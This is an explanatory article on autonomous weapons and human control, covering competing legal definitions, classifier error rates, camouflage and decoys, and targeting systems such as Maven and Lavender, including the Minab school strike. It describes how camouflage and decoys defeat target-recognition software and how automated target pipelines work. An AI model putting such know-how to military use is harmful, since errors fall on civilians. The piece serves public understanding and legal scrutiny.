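# Autonomous weapons and human control over perception, decisions and targeting

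## What autonomous weapons are and where humans can exercise control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People build, deploy and activate it, but they do not choose the particular tank, radar or person it hits. Some autonomous weapons are decades old, and many contain no artificial intelligence (AI). AI has widened the range of objects that a weapon's software can recognise. Armed forces now also use AI well before launching a weapon, to search surveillance data and suggest what to attack.

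States have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The Turkish news outlet Anews reported that in November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave its expert group two more years of work and left open whether the result will be legally binding. Much of the dispute is about how much human control a lawful attack needs, and at what moment. That is hard to discuss without knowing which weapons are at issue, and the main definitions differ more than they appear to.

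### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definitions depend mainly on what a weapon does. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, notes that the American categories are based on the operator's role in selecting and attacking targets, not on technical sophistication.

The broadest definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors detect heat, movement, weight, shapes or radar signals in its surroundings. It strikes when the readings fit a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle.

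The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive that American forces follow, defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". ("Engage" means attack.) Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version used "human operator", but dropping "human" changes little because the new directive defines an operator as a person. The directive's separate category of *semi-autonomous* weapons is more important. These are intended to attack only the individual targets, or the "specific target group", that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

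The third definition took the CCW's expert group in Geneva, the GGE on LAWS, years to produce. The group's negotiating draft, *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Under the draft, a system can still fit this description if a human set the parameters of its targets. The group adopted a final text in early September 2026, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed to it. Just before the adoption, the Chair said that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals to rely on a system's design purpose or primary function, but did not adopt them. The Chair also made a distinction close to the American one, between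 a formation that the attackers have themselves identified and a category of objects from which the system chooses. A system that chooses within a category still meets the definition.

All three definitions cover a ship's automatic defence gun supervised by a sailor, but they differ on other weapons. The ICRC counts the gun as an autonomous weapon, its term in the US directive is "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", and it has the capability that the Geneva text describes.

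The ICRC calls landmines unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a footstep or a vehicle sets them off without anyone having chosen that particular person or vehicle. The US directive does not apply to mines. The Geneva position is less clear, partly because of the word "identify". *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) recounts that delegations disputed the word in September 2025, and *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that it returned to the draft the following January. Each function added to a definition's list of functions narrows the definition, because a system must then perform all of them without an operator. A pressure plate reacts to weight, and one can doubt that it identifies anything.

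Homing missiles are harder to classify. Some lock on to a target only after launch. For example, a crew fires towards a tank column behind a hill, and the missile's seeker finds a tank when it gets there. The US directive classes this as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximise the chance that the seeker will find only the tanks the operator selected, so the label depends partly on how people use the missile. The ICRC leaves out weapons whose only autonomy lies in locking on to "pre-defined" targets, but it is debatable whether an unseen tank behind a hill is pre-defined. The Chair's reading of the Geneva text favours including the missile if its seeker can choose among whatever it meets, though a government could make the so far untested argument that its crew had picked a specific formation.

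Any future rules will apply only to what falls inside these boundaries. In August, the ICRC (2026) therefore called the definition in the July draft of the Geneva text workable and warned states not to narrow it. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced late and partly fundamental changes to the draft as a whole, according to the transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

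Autonomous weapons predate AI. Mines need no computer, and some defensive systems have had automatic modes for years. These include close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and active protection systems, which do a similar job for armoured vehicles. Militaries have mostly restricted how they use these defensive systems. They aim them at missiles and other military objects, often fix them in place, keep civilians out of the area, and have an operator on watch who can cancel an attack. They used mines far more freely, and the harm to civilians led states to write special treaties on them. The ICRC worries that newer weapons, including loitering munitions (small aircraft that circle over an area until they find a target to dive into), are now eroding the restrictions that kept the defensive systems tolerable.

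### One truck and three ways to attack it

"Drone", "AI targeting" and "autonomous weapon" mean different things, though news reports often use them interchangeably. Suppose an army wants to destroy a truck carrying ammunition along a road outside a town.

A drone is an aircraft with nobody on board, whether or not a person controls it. With a *remotely piloted drone*, a crew at a control station makes every choice about the truck. They watch the road through the aircraft's camera, find the truck, judge that it is the right one, choose the moment and fire. If a bus pulls alongside, they can wait.

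A *decision-support system* is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions. Here it might compare satellite images with intercepted radio traffic and put the truck on a list, with a location and perhaps a score. The software does not fire a weapon; the commander decides whether to attack the truck and may then use a piloted jet, artillery or a drone. For this reason, the ICRC excludes such software from its definition of autonomous weapons, but lists it as a separate source of risk in its guidance on military AI.

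With an *autonomous weapon*, the operator might give a loitering munition the profile of a military truck, launch it over ten kilometres of road and let it search for an hour. The operator decides whether to launch, where, for how long and against what kind of object, but nobody chooses the specific target. The munition may strike any object that fits the profile, or none. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that the person who activates such a weapon does not know specifically who or what it will strike, nor precisely where or when.

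The same aircraft can belong to more than one of these groups. A drone may have both piloted and autonomous modes, and a commander could use recommendation software to decide where to send autonomous munitions. A common intermediate case is terminal guidance, in which the operator picks the truck on a screen and software steers the drone through the last part of its flight. The operator still selects the target, so terminal guidance alone does not make a weapon autonomous under the ICRC's definition or the US directive.

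### The steps of an attack

Breaking the attack into steps makes it easier to see where a person can come in. Real operations loop back and skip ahead, but the order is roughly this:

| Step | What happens | What a person can do | With an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | A sensor or an informant picks up a vehicle on the road | Choose where to look, and for what | The weapon searches the area that the operator set |
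| Identify | An analyst or software puts it in a category: army truck, ambulance, farm lorry | Consult other sources, ask for a better view, reject the match | Software compares sensor readings with the target profile |
| Track | Sensors follow the vehicle | Notice changes, such as passengers getting in or a turn towards a market | Software follows it; a supervisor may be watching |
| Decide | The commander weighs the attack against the law and the mission | Approve, wait or refuse | The commander has already decided, at activation, for any vehicle that fits |
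| Strike | The weapon reaches the vehicle and detonates | Sometimes divert or abort | A supervisor can abort if the design, the radio link and the time allow |
| Assess | Observers check what the weapon hit | Order another strike, report civilian harm, stop using the weapon | The same, if anyone can see the place |

Software can do much of the work of finding and attacking targets without the weapon being classed as autonomous. Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize selected ones, time the shot and home in at the end, provided an operator keeps control over which targets to attack. The legal classification can therefore depend on a single step while machines perform nearly all the others, and classing a weapon as "not autonomous" does not guarantee that a person has examined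 the targets closely.

An autonomous weapon also moves the human decision earlier. The commander decides on a stretch of road and a class of vehicle, perhaps an hour before the explosion. In that hour the ammunition truck may have unloaded and picked up families leaving the town. A drone crew has some chance of seeing that, but a commander who has already launched an autonomous munition must have allowed for it or be able to call the munition back.

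### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human control in terms of a "loop" that runs from sensor to strike. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, no one takes part in the attack after the weapon is activated.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) roughly matches the first to the American semi-autonomous category and the second to operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But the terms are used loosely. The Congressional Research Service applies "out of the loop" to everything the American definition of an autonomous weapon covers, including guns that a sailor can switch off. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) pointed out that US policy does not require a human in the loop,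 although officials often say it does. The directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can be interpreted in many ways.

Being on the loop is also fragile because it depends on a working connection and enough time to react. If the enemy jams the radio link to the loitering munition, the operator is out of the loop, even though the weapon itself hasn't changed. When a missile is seconds away from a ship, a sailor watching the gun may have time to switch it off only if something already looked wrong.

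A person can be in the loop without understanding what is going on, as when someone approves forty targets an hour from a blurred image. The phrase "meaningful human control" is an attempt to require more than presence in the loop. A person has meaningful human control over an attack when he or she understands the weapon and its surroundings well enough, and can influence the attack enough, to direct it and answer for it. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* includes the requirement to understand both the weapon and the place where it operates, and some philosophers set stricter tests. States and experts agree more on the principle than on its details. The ICRC's *Expert Meeting* (2021) found broad agreement that "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control must remain, but much less clarity about what kind or how much.

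### The rules of war, and why they bind people

International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war, already applies to autonomous weapons. Three of its rules matter most here.

*Distinction* means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects. They also may not attack fighters who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight, and a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. *Proportionality* means that attackers may not strike even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. *Precautions* means taking all feasible care to check the target, choose a weapon and time that put fewer civilians at risk, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

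A warship is a military object by its nature and remains one, but an ordinary truck is a civilian object that becomes a lawful target when it is used to carry ammunition. A sensor that measures shape and heat cannot detect whether the truck is carrying shells or flour. The ICRC considers it difficult, if not impossible, to ensure that an autonomous weapon strikes such objects only when they are lawful targets. It sees even greater difficulty with human targets. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and one about to raise it may look much alike to a sensor, but the law protects only the soldier who is surrendering.

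The law places duties on people, not on whatever selects the targets, partly because states and armed groups act only through human beings. The treaty rule on precautions, for example, is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Proportionality also requires human judgement. Someone has to weigh lives against military advantage, which share no common unit, for a particular place and time, and be answerable if the decision was indefensible. A machine cannot owe a duty or stand trial, and the Geneva draft of December 2025 states that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

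The ICRC does not argue that a person must approve every strike. It holds that each attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a human activates it, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this. The commander must therefore judge, at activation, every strike the weapon could carry out across the whole area and period in which it is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under tight limits on targets and surroundings. In a statement put on record before the United Nations group adopted its text, Turkey also denied that the law requires constant direct control at every phase, but it rejected any reading of "control" and "human judgment" as a new legal standard. Both accept that a person can exercise control before launch, but they disagree about whether states need new rules on how tightly that person must confine the weapon.

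## How software identifies targets and why it errs

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance what its software will treat as a target, and one who works from a list of recommended targets has to judge how far to trust its labels. In both cases, the software often identifies targets with a *classifier*, a program trained to sort images or signals into categories. Classifiers miss some real targets and flag some things that are not targets. How often these errors affect civilians depends on the software and, more than most people expect, on how many real targets are present.

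### From a sensor reading to a label

A camera produces a grid of pixels, and software can treat the signal from a radar or microphone in much the same way. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) surveys work on synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground as an aircraft or satellite moves over it. The survey divides target recognition into two steps. *Detection* finds the patches of a large image that may contain a target. *Classification* then gives each patch a category, such as "oil tanker". Many current programs do both in one pass.

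Developers train software to recognize tanks from labeled images instead of writing it a definition of a tank. People draw boxes around the vehicles in thousands of images and label each one. A neural network, which is a long chain of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, then predicts the labels, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers after each batch so that the right labels score higher. The trained network gives high scores to whatever patterns went with "tank" in those images. These may be the barrel and the tracks, as intended, but they could also be the muddy field in which most of the tanks were standing.

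The object is also often tiny. A US intelligence official told The Cipher Brief that in face matching at American airports, the traveller's face fills about 80% of the camera's view. Imagery analysts, by contrast, want software to find things that fill a minute fraction of the picture and that someone is trying to hide.

For each patch, the network produces a *confidence score*, for example 0.83 for "military truck". It is safe to read this as an 83% chance that the object is a military truck only if developers have compared the scores with real outcomes and the mix of objects resembles the mix in that comparison. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) says there is little doctrine for handling such scores in operations. Pierson was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite and aerial imagery for the US government.

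An engineer or an officer then picks a *threshold*, the score above which the software reports a target. A low threshold catches nearly every army truck but also flags many farm lorries, and raising it reduces the false alarms but misses more army trucks. Better software can reduce both errors, but as long as some lorries score higher than some army trucks, no threshold avoids both. Whoever sets the threshold does so before any attack, perhaps months before, and in effect decides how many civilian vehicles may end up on the list to catch one more military one.

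### Why the surroundings matter so much

Suppose that 10,000 vehicles pass through an area and 100 of them are military. At the chosen threshold, the classifier finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the others. That sounds respectable. But 5% of 9,900 civilian vehicles is 495, against 90 real finds, so only 15% of the 585 vehicles on the list are military. Now suppose the army moves the same software, with the same threshold, to a front where half of the vehicles are military:

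| | Mostly civilian road | Front line |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Military vehicles | 100 | 5,000 |
| Military vehicles flagged (90%) | 90 | 4,500 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged (5%) | 495 | 250 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 95% |

Neither error rate has changed. If *m* is the military share of the traffic, *h* the share of military vehicles that the software finds, and *f* the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags, then

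share of flags that are right = *mh* / (*mh* + (1 − *m*)*f*)

When *m* is very small, the false alarms swamp the real finds unless *f* is smaller still.

Raising the threshold only partly solves the problem. Suppose a stricter setting flags 70% of the military vehicles and 1% of the civilian ones. The list shrinks to 169 vehicles, but 99 of them are still civilian, and the software misses 30 military vehicles. To find 90 of the 100 military vehicles on the civilian road with 95% of its flags correct, the software could flag only about five of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, a false-alarm rate a hundred times lower than the original 5%.

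A published error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the setting. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, detects drones by their sound. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* gives its false-alarm rate as 1.6%, drawing on a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Whether most of Zvook's alarms are real depends on how many of the sounds it picks up come from drones, which will differ between a night of heavy attacks and a quiet one. Zvook's operators can tolerate quite a few false alarms because each one mostly just takes up some attention, but an army that attacks what its software flags can tolerate fewer.

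The worked example also assumes that the two error rates stay the same from one place to the next. In tests, they don't.

### What tests have measured

Armies publish little about the accuracy of their systems. For instance, ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* gives no accuracy figure for the US Army's recognition software, though it reports that the Army tried the software with an operational unit, trains it on hidden and camouflaged targets, and plans a live flight test in Arizona.

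Defence institutes and companies have disclosed more about software that is not in service. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on footage that no developer could have used in training. The footage consisted of 3,316 frames from military sites in France and Norway, some with snow or rain and some with trees partly in the way. The best detector reached an average precision of 29%. This does not mean that the software was right 29% of the time. Average precision summarises performance across all thresholds, and a detector that finds everything and flags nothing else scores 100%. For small objects seen from the air (under 32 by 32 pixels), no detector scored above 10% on a stricter version of the measure. People who appeared large in the picture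 were much easier to detect, at around 60%.

Those results are poor, but there are reasons not to read too much into them. The developers had trained the detectors on civilian pictures. Some of the lost points came from boxes that left out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter in the field. The test also grouped cars, vans and tanks together as "vehicle", so it didn't measure whether the detectors could tell civilian vehicles from military ones, the distinction that matters in an attack.

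Training on the right kind of images can make accuracy much higher. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of about 96% on MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of military vehicles. The paper warns that the result may not carry over to new data, even from the same source, especially if researchers pick the best of several saved versions of a model. The best version still confused the BMP-2, a tracked infantry vehicle, with the BTR-70, a wheeled troop carrier. High accuracy at sorting vehicle types also does not show how many false alarms the same software would raise on a road full of ordinary traffic.

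According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, recognition software on Ukrainian drones once worked at 300 metres and now works at about one kilometre on average in combat, and up to two in ideal conditions. The added range matters a good deal to an attacker, but a drone can still lock on to the wrong vehicle at any of these distances.

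The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video and has since turned it into a command system. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that its accuracy was about 80% a week into its first combat trials. In the best-known comparison with people, now dated, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. Nordot repeated these figures, which come without a false-alarm rate, so one cannot work out from them what share of the soldiers' or the software's identifications would have been right on a given road.

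### Unfamiliar conditions, camouflage and decoys

Maven's trouble with snow is an instance of *domain shift*, a difference between the conditions in training and the conditions in use. Season, soil, camera height and weather can all cause it. Liezenga and colleagues found that extra training can have a narrow benefit. When they trained one detector further on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities, its average precision rose from 17.5% to 27.1% on aerial footage but fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on footage from the ground.

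An enemy can cause domain shift on purpose by camouflaging its vehicles. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types. They then tested it on vehicles under branches, netting and multi-spectral covers, which are designed to hide vehicles from several kinds of sensor. Performance dropped substantially, even though most of the vehicles were close to the camera and plainly visible, because the camouflage hid the details that distinguish one armoured vehicle from another. The researchers then used image-generating software to add camouflage to the training pictures. This raised average precision by about 20 points for foliage and 14 for netting, but only by about 4 for multi-spectral covers, and that smaller gain required extra tuning on real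 examples.

So engineers can repair a weakness if they know which one to expect, but keeping up with new ones is hard. According to CSIS, Ukrainian software can detect decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but it needs constant new data from the battlefield as the other side adapts. Pierson makes a similar point about American models and adds that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the images they would need for retraining.

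Decoys exploit a classifier's reliance on appearance. An inflatable tank with the right outline and heat may score as high as a real one. An attacker who is fooled wastes a missile, and the strike may harm people living nearby. Tricks aimed at the software itself have a more mixed record. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) tested patterned patches designed to hide vehicles from detectors. The patches were added digitally to overhead images of cars, and most were easier to detect than the vehicles.

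### Records that have gone out of date

A target label can also come from a database, in which case the quality of image recognition may not matter. On 28 February 2026 two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American records still listed it as military.

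The change was fairly easy to see. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) describes satellite images in which walls and separate entrances appear complete by 2017, and a 2018 image showing a football pitch and brightly painted walls. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Defense Intelligence Agency's coding still placed the building inside the base, according to Just Security, and officers reportedly drew up the coordinates without checking that coding against current imagery.

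Much of this account comes from anonymous officials, since the Pentagon had not released its investigation by late September. The same officials said that some staff had expected Maven to flag stale information, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which retells a CNN report, says that alerts in the targeting systems marked some Iranian records as out of date and that commanders approved strikes anyway to save time. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), citing the same CNN report, says that analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. This order has some logic because buildings do not move,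 but people can change what a building is used for.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the reliance on old intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. United Nations investigators reached a similar view in September and said the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence.

### Surrender, injury and civilian status

In Minab, a label took the place of a legal judgement. Somebody had once entered the building in a database as a "Revolutionary Guard facility", but whether it was a lawful target that Saturday depended on what people were using it for.

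Engineers can train a classifier to recognise "person", "person with rifle" and perhaps a uniform, but the law uses other categories. A wounded soldier on the ground and a soldier taking cover may look identical in a single frame, and telling them apart may depend on knowing whether the soldier has moved in the past ten minutes. People signal surrender however they can, such as with raised hands, a white cloth or a radio call, and some fake it. A farmer may carry a rifle to guard his sheep. A man in civilian clothes may lose his legal protection from attack while he helps to aim a mortar that is outside the picture.

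Training data are another problem. Engineers can easily photograph tanks on a test range, but real images of people surrendering are scarce. Whether someone is a civilian is also a legal conclusion, which the person labelling the images often can't draw from a picture any better than the software can.

A sharper camera would help only partly, because much of the missing information lies outside the image, in earlier events or reports from other sources. The NGA's director told Defense One (2025) that to distinguish combatants from non-combatants "you need to have layers" of data. A drone that acts on its own classification has only the data it carries or can receive. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman says such software compares the camera's picture with stored examples and steers towards the match, without understanding the situation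 as an operator would. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* covers simulated tests by the evaluation company Vals on general-purpose AI models from eight companies. The models, which are not fielded targeting systems, regularly identified civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as military targets.

According to The Decoder, President Zelenskyy said in 2026 that Russian troops had surrendered to a Ukrainian force made up entirely of drones and ground robots. In a similar operation in December 2024, operators steered the ground robots by remote control. If the later operation worked the same way, a person was controlling the robots and could recognise a surrender.

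### How people compare

People also misidentify targets, as defenders of the software point out. In August 2021, people controlled an American drone strike in Kabul from start to finish, but they misidentified the target and killed ten civilians. CSIS lists human fatigue, stress and uneven skill among the reasons for handing recognition to software.

Few measured comparisons of people and software exist, and their results differ. Soldiers outperformed Maven in the 2024 figures. Pierson writes that some models outperform people at detection or classification, but gives no numbers. *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026) compared how well people and neural networks recognised partly hidden objects. People did worse when the covering was coloured as camouflage, especially when its colours came from the surrounding scene. Most transformers, a newer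 type of network, showed a similar trend, while older networks did worst with neutral colours. People and software can evidently fail on different images, which is a reason to use both. To find out which is safer in an attack, researchers would have to give both the same military images under the same time pressure, and count false alarms as well as misses.

Software and human analysts with the same error rate would still err in different ways. Ten analysts will often misread different things, and one may object to another's conclusion. A thousand drones running the same classifier will tend to make the same mistake about the same shape, much as Patriot air-defence batteries classed friendly aircraft as missiles more than once in 2003. However, engineers can correct the classifier on every drone with one update, which they cannot do with analysts.

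Adding a human check reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose an analyst reviews the 585 flags from the civilian road, keeps 90% of the military vehicles and rejects 90% of the civilian ones. That leaves 81 military vehicles and about 50 civilian ones, so nearly four in ten of the remaining flags are still wrong. This calculation assumes that the analyst's errors are independent of the software's. If the analyst sees only the same blurred image, they are likely to mistake the same lorries for military vehicles as the classifier did.

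## How software recommends targets to commanders

The analyst in that calculation looks at the images. An officer who approves strikes in a large air campaign may instead work from a file compiled by software, which gives a location, a category and a suggested weapon. Decision-support systems formally leave the decision to the officer, but how much is left to decide depends on what happened before the officer saw the file.

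### How a target file comes together

Armies keep the details secret, but published accounts suggest that the American Maven Smart System and Israel's systems follow a similar sequence. The software merges data from many sources, scores and ranks possible targets, matches a weapon to each one, and sends a file to people for approval.

Maven merges more than 150 data inputs, according to a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times carried. For the truck, they might include a satellite image of a truck at a depot, a phone signal moving along the road and an old database entry for the depot. Before anyone looks at the result, rules in the software set how close in time and place two readings must be to count as the same truck, and which record takes priority when two conflict. The officer sees one dot on a map with one label. The dot may look exactly the same even if the driver sold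 his phone last week or the army gave up the depot two years ago.

The software then scores each candidate, sorts the list and drops everything below a threshold, so an officer considers only the candidates that remain. The score may reflect how likely the object is to be military, how much its destruction would help the plan, or both. If the designers multiply the two, a truck that is 60% likely to be military and has a value of 10 scores 6, while a truck that is 95% likely to be military and has a value of 5 scores 4.75. The more doubtful truck ranks higher, and an officer who sees only the ranking cannot tell why.

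International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* reports that Maven also suggests weapons and the order in which to use them. These suggestions affect the legal judgement, because the weapon and the timing largely determine the civilian harm that a commander has to weigh against the military gain. A large bomb damages more houses than a small missile, and a ten-minute delay might let a bus clear the road. An officer who receives only one pairing of target and weapon, with a single estimate of how many people are nearby, may never see the option that would have put fewer of them at risk.

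Finally, people review the file. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders have traditionally all taken part in the American process, and Maven now comes between the first intelligence and the later reviews. The reviewers can approve the strike, refuse it or ask for more information. But they will not easily notice what is missing from the file unless they go back to the raw intelligence, which takes the time that the software was meant to save.

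People made all of these choices in advance, for thousands of targets at once. Engineers wrote the merging rules, and officers set the threshold. The officer who approves a particular file may not know what those choices were.

### Lavender and Gospel

The most detailed account of such a system in use comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In November 2023 and April 2024, the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described two systems. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings that the army says militants use, and Lavender marks people. A third program, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they went home. The main source for Lavender is +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), which draws on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

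Common Dreams reports that Gospel listed dozens of buildings as targets in a single day. The Conversation relays the claim that it did so "almost automatically", and that one former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory".

According to the officers, the army gave the Lavender software data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which characteristics they shared. It then rated almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had described a similar machine in a 2021 book under a pen name. The book's examples of characteristics that would raise a rating include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, though many civilians also change phones and move house during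 a war.

Four of the officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that this was the peak, and that the number changed with the score needed to be marked. He said that when too few people scored high enough, the army attacked people with lower scores, and that his superiors kept shouting for more targets.

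The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names from Lavender's lists and judged 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

If one name in ten was wrong across the whole list, the army had marked about 3,700 people by mistake. The 90% figure may not have held, because the share of flags that are right usually falls when someone lowers the threshold, and B. says the army lowered it. The check also measured affiliation with Hamas, which is not the same as being a lawful target. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data for "Hamas operative" included civil defence workers. If the check used the same loose category, a flagged rescue worker could have counted as a correct identification.

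The officers also said Lavender sometimes mistakenly flagged police, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people who had a militant's old phone. A careful reviewer might have caught some of these mistakes, but B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women. This check could not reveal whether the software had marked the wrong man. A separate review of expected civilian harm still followed, but +972 Magazine reports that the software that estimated how many civilians were in each home was inaccurate.

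Much of the killing in this account resulted from human policy, however. The officers said the army preferred to bomb junior suspects at home, usually at night and with unguided bombs. Two of them said it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect. Bombing under those rules would have killed many families even if every name on the list had been correct.

The Israeli army rejects the account. It denied to +972 Magazine that any such kill list exists, and said that its tools only assist officers and that an analyst must independently verify each target. +972 Magazine had shared its material with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024). Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the reply to the Guardian, in which the army called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules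 on proportionality and precautions.

In a private lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, the head of the AI centre in the army's Unit 8200 described a system that learns from known militants and rates other Palestinians by their similarity to them. He said the army then ranks the results and sets a threshold, and people make the final decisions. His account, in footage obtained by +972 Magazine, is hard to reconcile with the word "database" and is good evidence that the army had a scoring tool of this kind. The lecture does not corroborate the 37,000 names, the 10% error rate or the 20 seconds, which all come from the anonymous officers.

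In September 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and said that using them risked violating the laws of war. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Its author had earlier thought that Gospel played a limited role, but the reporting on Lavender made him doubt this. He cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

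### Maven in the war with Iran

American officials have been much more open, at least about the output of their system, Maven. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, as saying that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day.

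Maven might have "helped" by proposing a target, or only by managing the paperwork for one that analysts had chosen years before, and the total does not separate these cases. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a more specific report from The Washington Post. Two anonymous sources said that as planners prepared for the war, Maven generated hundreds of possible targets, supplied exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. It also analysed the results of strikes afterwards.

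Claims about speed vary a lot, partly because they cover different parts of the work. People involved in the Pentagon's investigation of the Minab strike told Bloomberg that staff once took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that the whole process from detection to strike shrank from as much as 72 hours to a few. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* repeats a claim that 20 soldiers using Maven in exercises did work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but an exercise is easier than a war. The military still evidently finds the system useful, as Harper reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

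Technology from at least three companies was involved. Besides Palantir's software, Maven contains large language models, programs that can summarise text and answer questions in ordinary language. The Washington Post's sources said one of these models was Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic was by then in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment.

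The evidence about xAI's model, Grok, comes from a sworn statement by Stanley, reported by Common Dreams, that a government version of Grok within Maven "enabled" American forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. A sworn statement is better evidence than an anonymous remark, but the government had a reason to stress how much the military needs Grok. It filed the statement to defend the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit, according to Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026). Stanley's total also covers the whole opening phase and does not show how much Grok contributed compared with Claude or with Maven's other software.

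### The school in Minab

According to people involved in the Pentagon's investigation, the site of the elementary school in Minab was entered into Maven before the strike with an outdated military classification, along with other potential targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

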